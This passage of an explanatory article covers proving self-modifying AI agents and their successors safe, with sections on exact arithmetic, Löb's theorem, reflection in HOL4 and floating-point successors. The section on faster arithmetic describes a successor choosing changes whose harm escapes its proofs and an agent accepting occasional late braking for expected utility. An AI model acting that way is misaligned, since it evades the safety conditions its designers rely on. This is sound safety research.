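Allowances that shrink more slowly need far fewer bits. If the nth successor may deviate by up to 0.25/(n(n + 1)), the total deviation stays below 0.25, because 1/(1 × 2) + 1/(2 × 3) + 1/(3 × 4) + … never exceeds 1. The millionth successor needs only about 42 bits after the binary point.

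Proving every successor against one fixed specification, such as a control envelope, is simpler than proving each against its predecessor. Each successor can then use the full margin of 0.25, and nothing accumulates across generations. But the agent must pass on the specification unchanged. If every generation converted a speed limit to new units and rounded it, the limit would drift. With integers or fractions, the agent can check that the old and new limits are exactly equal.

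Exact arithmetic reduces the rounding part of δ to zero. If each successor gives the same results as its predecessor, the last one gives the same results as the first. However, an agent usually builds a successor to get different behaviour, for example after retraining a neural network. Exact arithmetic does not limit deliberate changes, so the agent still needs the fixed specification.

### The Löbian obstacle

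Suppose a parent agent and its successor use the same proof system, T, and the successor takes an action only when T proves that the action is safe. To conclude from this that all of the successor's actions will be safe, the parent needs the principle that whatever T proves is true.

By Löb's theorem, a proof system T can prove "if T proves X, then X is true" only when it can already prove X. If T could prove this for every X, it could prove it for 0 = 1, and would therefore prove 0 = 1, which would make it useless for safety. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this problem the Löbian obstacle.

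Exact arithmetic can't remove the obstacle, because it arises in reasoning about whole numbers, which involves no rounding. Gödel showed how to encode proofs as whole numbers, so a system that can reason about whole numbers can make statements about its own proofs. Tarski's algorithm avoids this problem because formulas about real numbers that use only addition, multiplication and comparison cannot define the set of whole numbers.

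A parent can prove that a weaker proof system is sound, and so trust a successor that uses it. But if every successor uses a weaker system than its parent, and the first parent's system is only finitely many levels above the weakest, some descendant will have no weaker system left to give its successor. Exact arithmetic doesn't increase the number of generations this allows.

Demski and colleagues study agents that reason with probabilities instead of proofs, citing Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. They call their results mathematical sketches. One result assumes that the agent never has trouble coordinating its own decisions, which they consider too close to assuming that the agent trusts itself.

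### Reflection in a working prover

In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) built part of a solution in the theorem prover HOL4. They used a copy of HOL4's logic defined inside HOL4 and wrote a tool that proves statements of the form "if the inner logic proves X, then X is true". This doesn't contradict Löb's theorem, because the outer logic also assumes that there is a strongly inaccessible cardinal, an infinite size so large that the usual axioms of set theory cannot prove it exists.

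The tool uses this assumption to construct a mathematical model of the inner logic. An earlier theorem shows that everything the inner logic proves is true in the model. The tool then proves that X means the same inside the model as outside.

Fallenstein and Kumar's example is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with an updated version. If updates can't change the replacement mechanism, the developers need to prove it sound only once. If they can, the new version may need to reason about its own updates in the same way. The basic method doesn't allow this, because proofs in the inner logic can't use the extra assumption.

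Fallenstein and Kumar solve this by counting updates. Let Safe(t, v) mean that version v, and any later versions it permits, behave safely for t updates. Before installing v, the system requires a proof that, for every t, Safe(t, v) follows from the existence of t nested cardinals of this kind. Trusting that proof requires one more cardinal, but installing v uses up one update. The two changes cancel out, so every version can apply the same rule to the next. The first version needs the assumption for every t, which holds in a model based on a still larger kind of cardinal.

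The tool has about 1,800 lines of code and 1,000 lines of supporting proofs, but Fallenstein and Kumar left building a self-modifying system for future work. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by Fallenstein's institute, MIRI, reports that they ran into difficulties that the theory had not made obvious. The most important came from HOL's polymorphism, which lets one definition apply to many types of object. They planned to build toy agents in HOL next.

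In this scheme, number formats matter only in the definition of Safe, which the method leaves almost entirely open. Someone still has to prove that the first system behaves safely until it replaces itself. If Safe describes the program's variables as real numbers, every proof in the chain still needs proof transfer.

### Is a universal verifier necessary?

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, claims that no AI system can be both truly general and verifiably safe over time. The preprint relies heavily on Rice's theorem. By this theorem, if some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. Gumbau Mezquita extends this to the question of whether a safe program will remain safe after it modifies itself.

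These theorems concern a verifier that must give an answer for every program. An agent building a successor needs a proof for only one program and can reject any candidate it can't prove safe. It will reject some safe candidates, but Rice's theorem doesn't prevent it from proving others safe. Schmidhuber makes the related point that the theorem's infinite domains are irrelevant to a machine that will face a limited number of events.

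Gumbau Mezquita accepts that one fixed system can be verified at one moment. He argues that containment methods, such as shielding a system from unsafe actions, each sacrifice generality, speed or exactness. His theorems therefore rule out a universal test for safe successors, but not a chain in which each successor comes with its own proof.

### Compilers, faults and wrong specifications

An agent may prove that a function in its prover's logic is safe, but its successor runs as machine code. Myreen and Owens (2014), in *Proof-producing translation of higher-order logic into ML*, automate part of getting from one to the other. Their tool translates functions from HOL into CakeML and, for each one, proves a theorem relating the code to the original function. CakeML has integers of unlimited length, so the translation doesn't introduce overflow, although the successor can still run out of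 memory.

The agent's proof checker needs to be correct too. In *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*, Kumar, Arthan and colleagues (2015) used an unverified prover to verify the core of a theorem prover written in CakeML. They also discuss the barriers to a prover truly verifying itself.

Hardware faults can accumulate over generations much as rounding errors do. If each replacement independently has a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong, the chance of at least one failure in a million replacements is about 63%. Schmidhuber suggests that a probabilistic Gödel machine may be the most realistic kind, because all physical hardware makes errors. Its proof checker would have to treat every theorem as only probably true.

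A mistake in the specification can also last for generations. Harikishan's input file for the pendulum omitted one of the limits, and if every successor had to meet that specification, none would have to respect the missing limit. A Gödel machine can change its utility function only if the change is an improvement according to the old function, so correcting a mistake in that function would often not qualify.

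### When a successor wants faster arithmetic

A successor could gain speed by dropping exact arithmetic. Schmidhuber's utility function takes computing time into account, and he gives doubling a subroutine's speed as an example of a change that may be easy to prove worthwhile. Replacing fractions with floating point can look like a similar improvement.

This is especially risky if the agent's proofs treat all variables as real numbers. The exact program and its floating-point version then have the same model, so the agent can easily prove that they make the same decisions and that the floating-point version is faster. If the program is the braking clock, the successor will brake one tick late. Searching for faster code would therefore tend to select changes whose harm does not appear in the proof.

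A proof about the actual bits would reveal that the faster code sometimes brakes late, but an agent that maximises expected utility might still switch to it. Suppose the faster code gains one unit of utility an hour but loses 1,000 units by braking late once every 10,000 hours. Switching then gains 0.9 units an hour on average. If the agent must never brake late, its designers have to make this a separate condition for replacement.

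To drop exact arithmetic safely, the agent would have to prove one of two things:

- *The new code makes the same decision for every permitted input.* This is realistic for integers with a range check, or for floating point with an exact stage for close decisions.
- *Every decision meets the fixed specification despite rounding.* This suits physical control, where there is usually a safety margin.

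In both cases, it would also have to prove that the new code meets its deadlines in the worst case.

The time needed to produce a proof also matters. Ammann (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, argues that AI agents now write software much faster than anyone can verify it. After a change, floating-point code may need a new error analysis, while integer code often needs only a new range check. Schmidhuber's utility function accounts for the time spent searching for proofs as well as the time spent running the code. For an agent that replaces itself often, finding proofs faster could therefore make up for some of the time lost to exact arithmetic.
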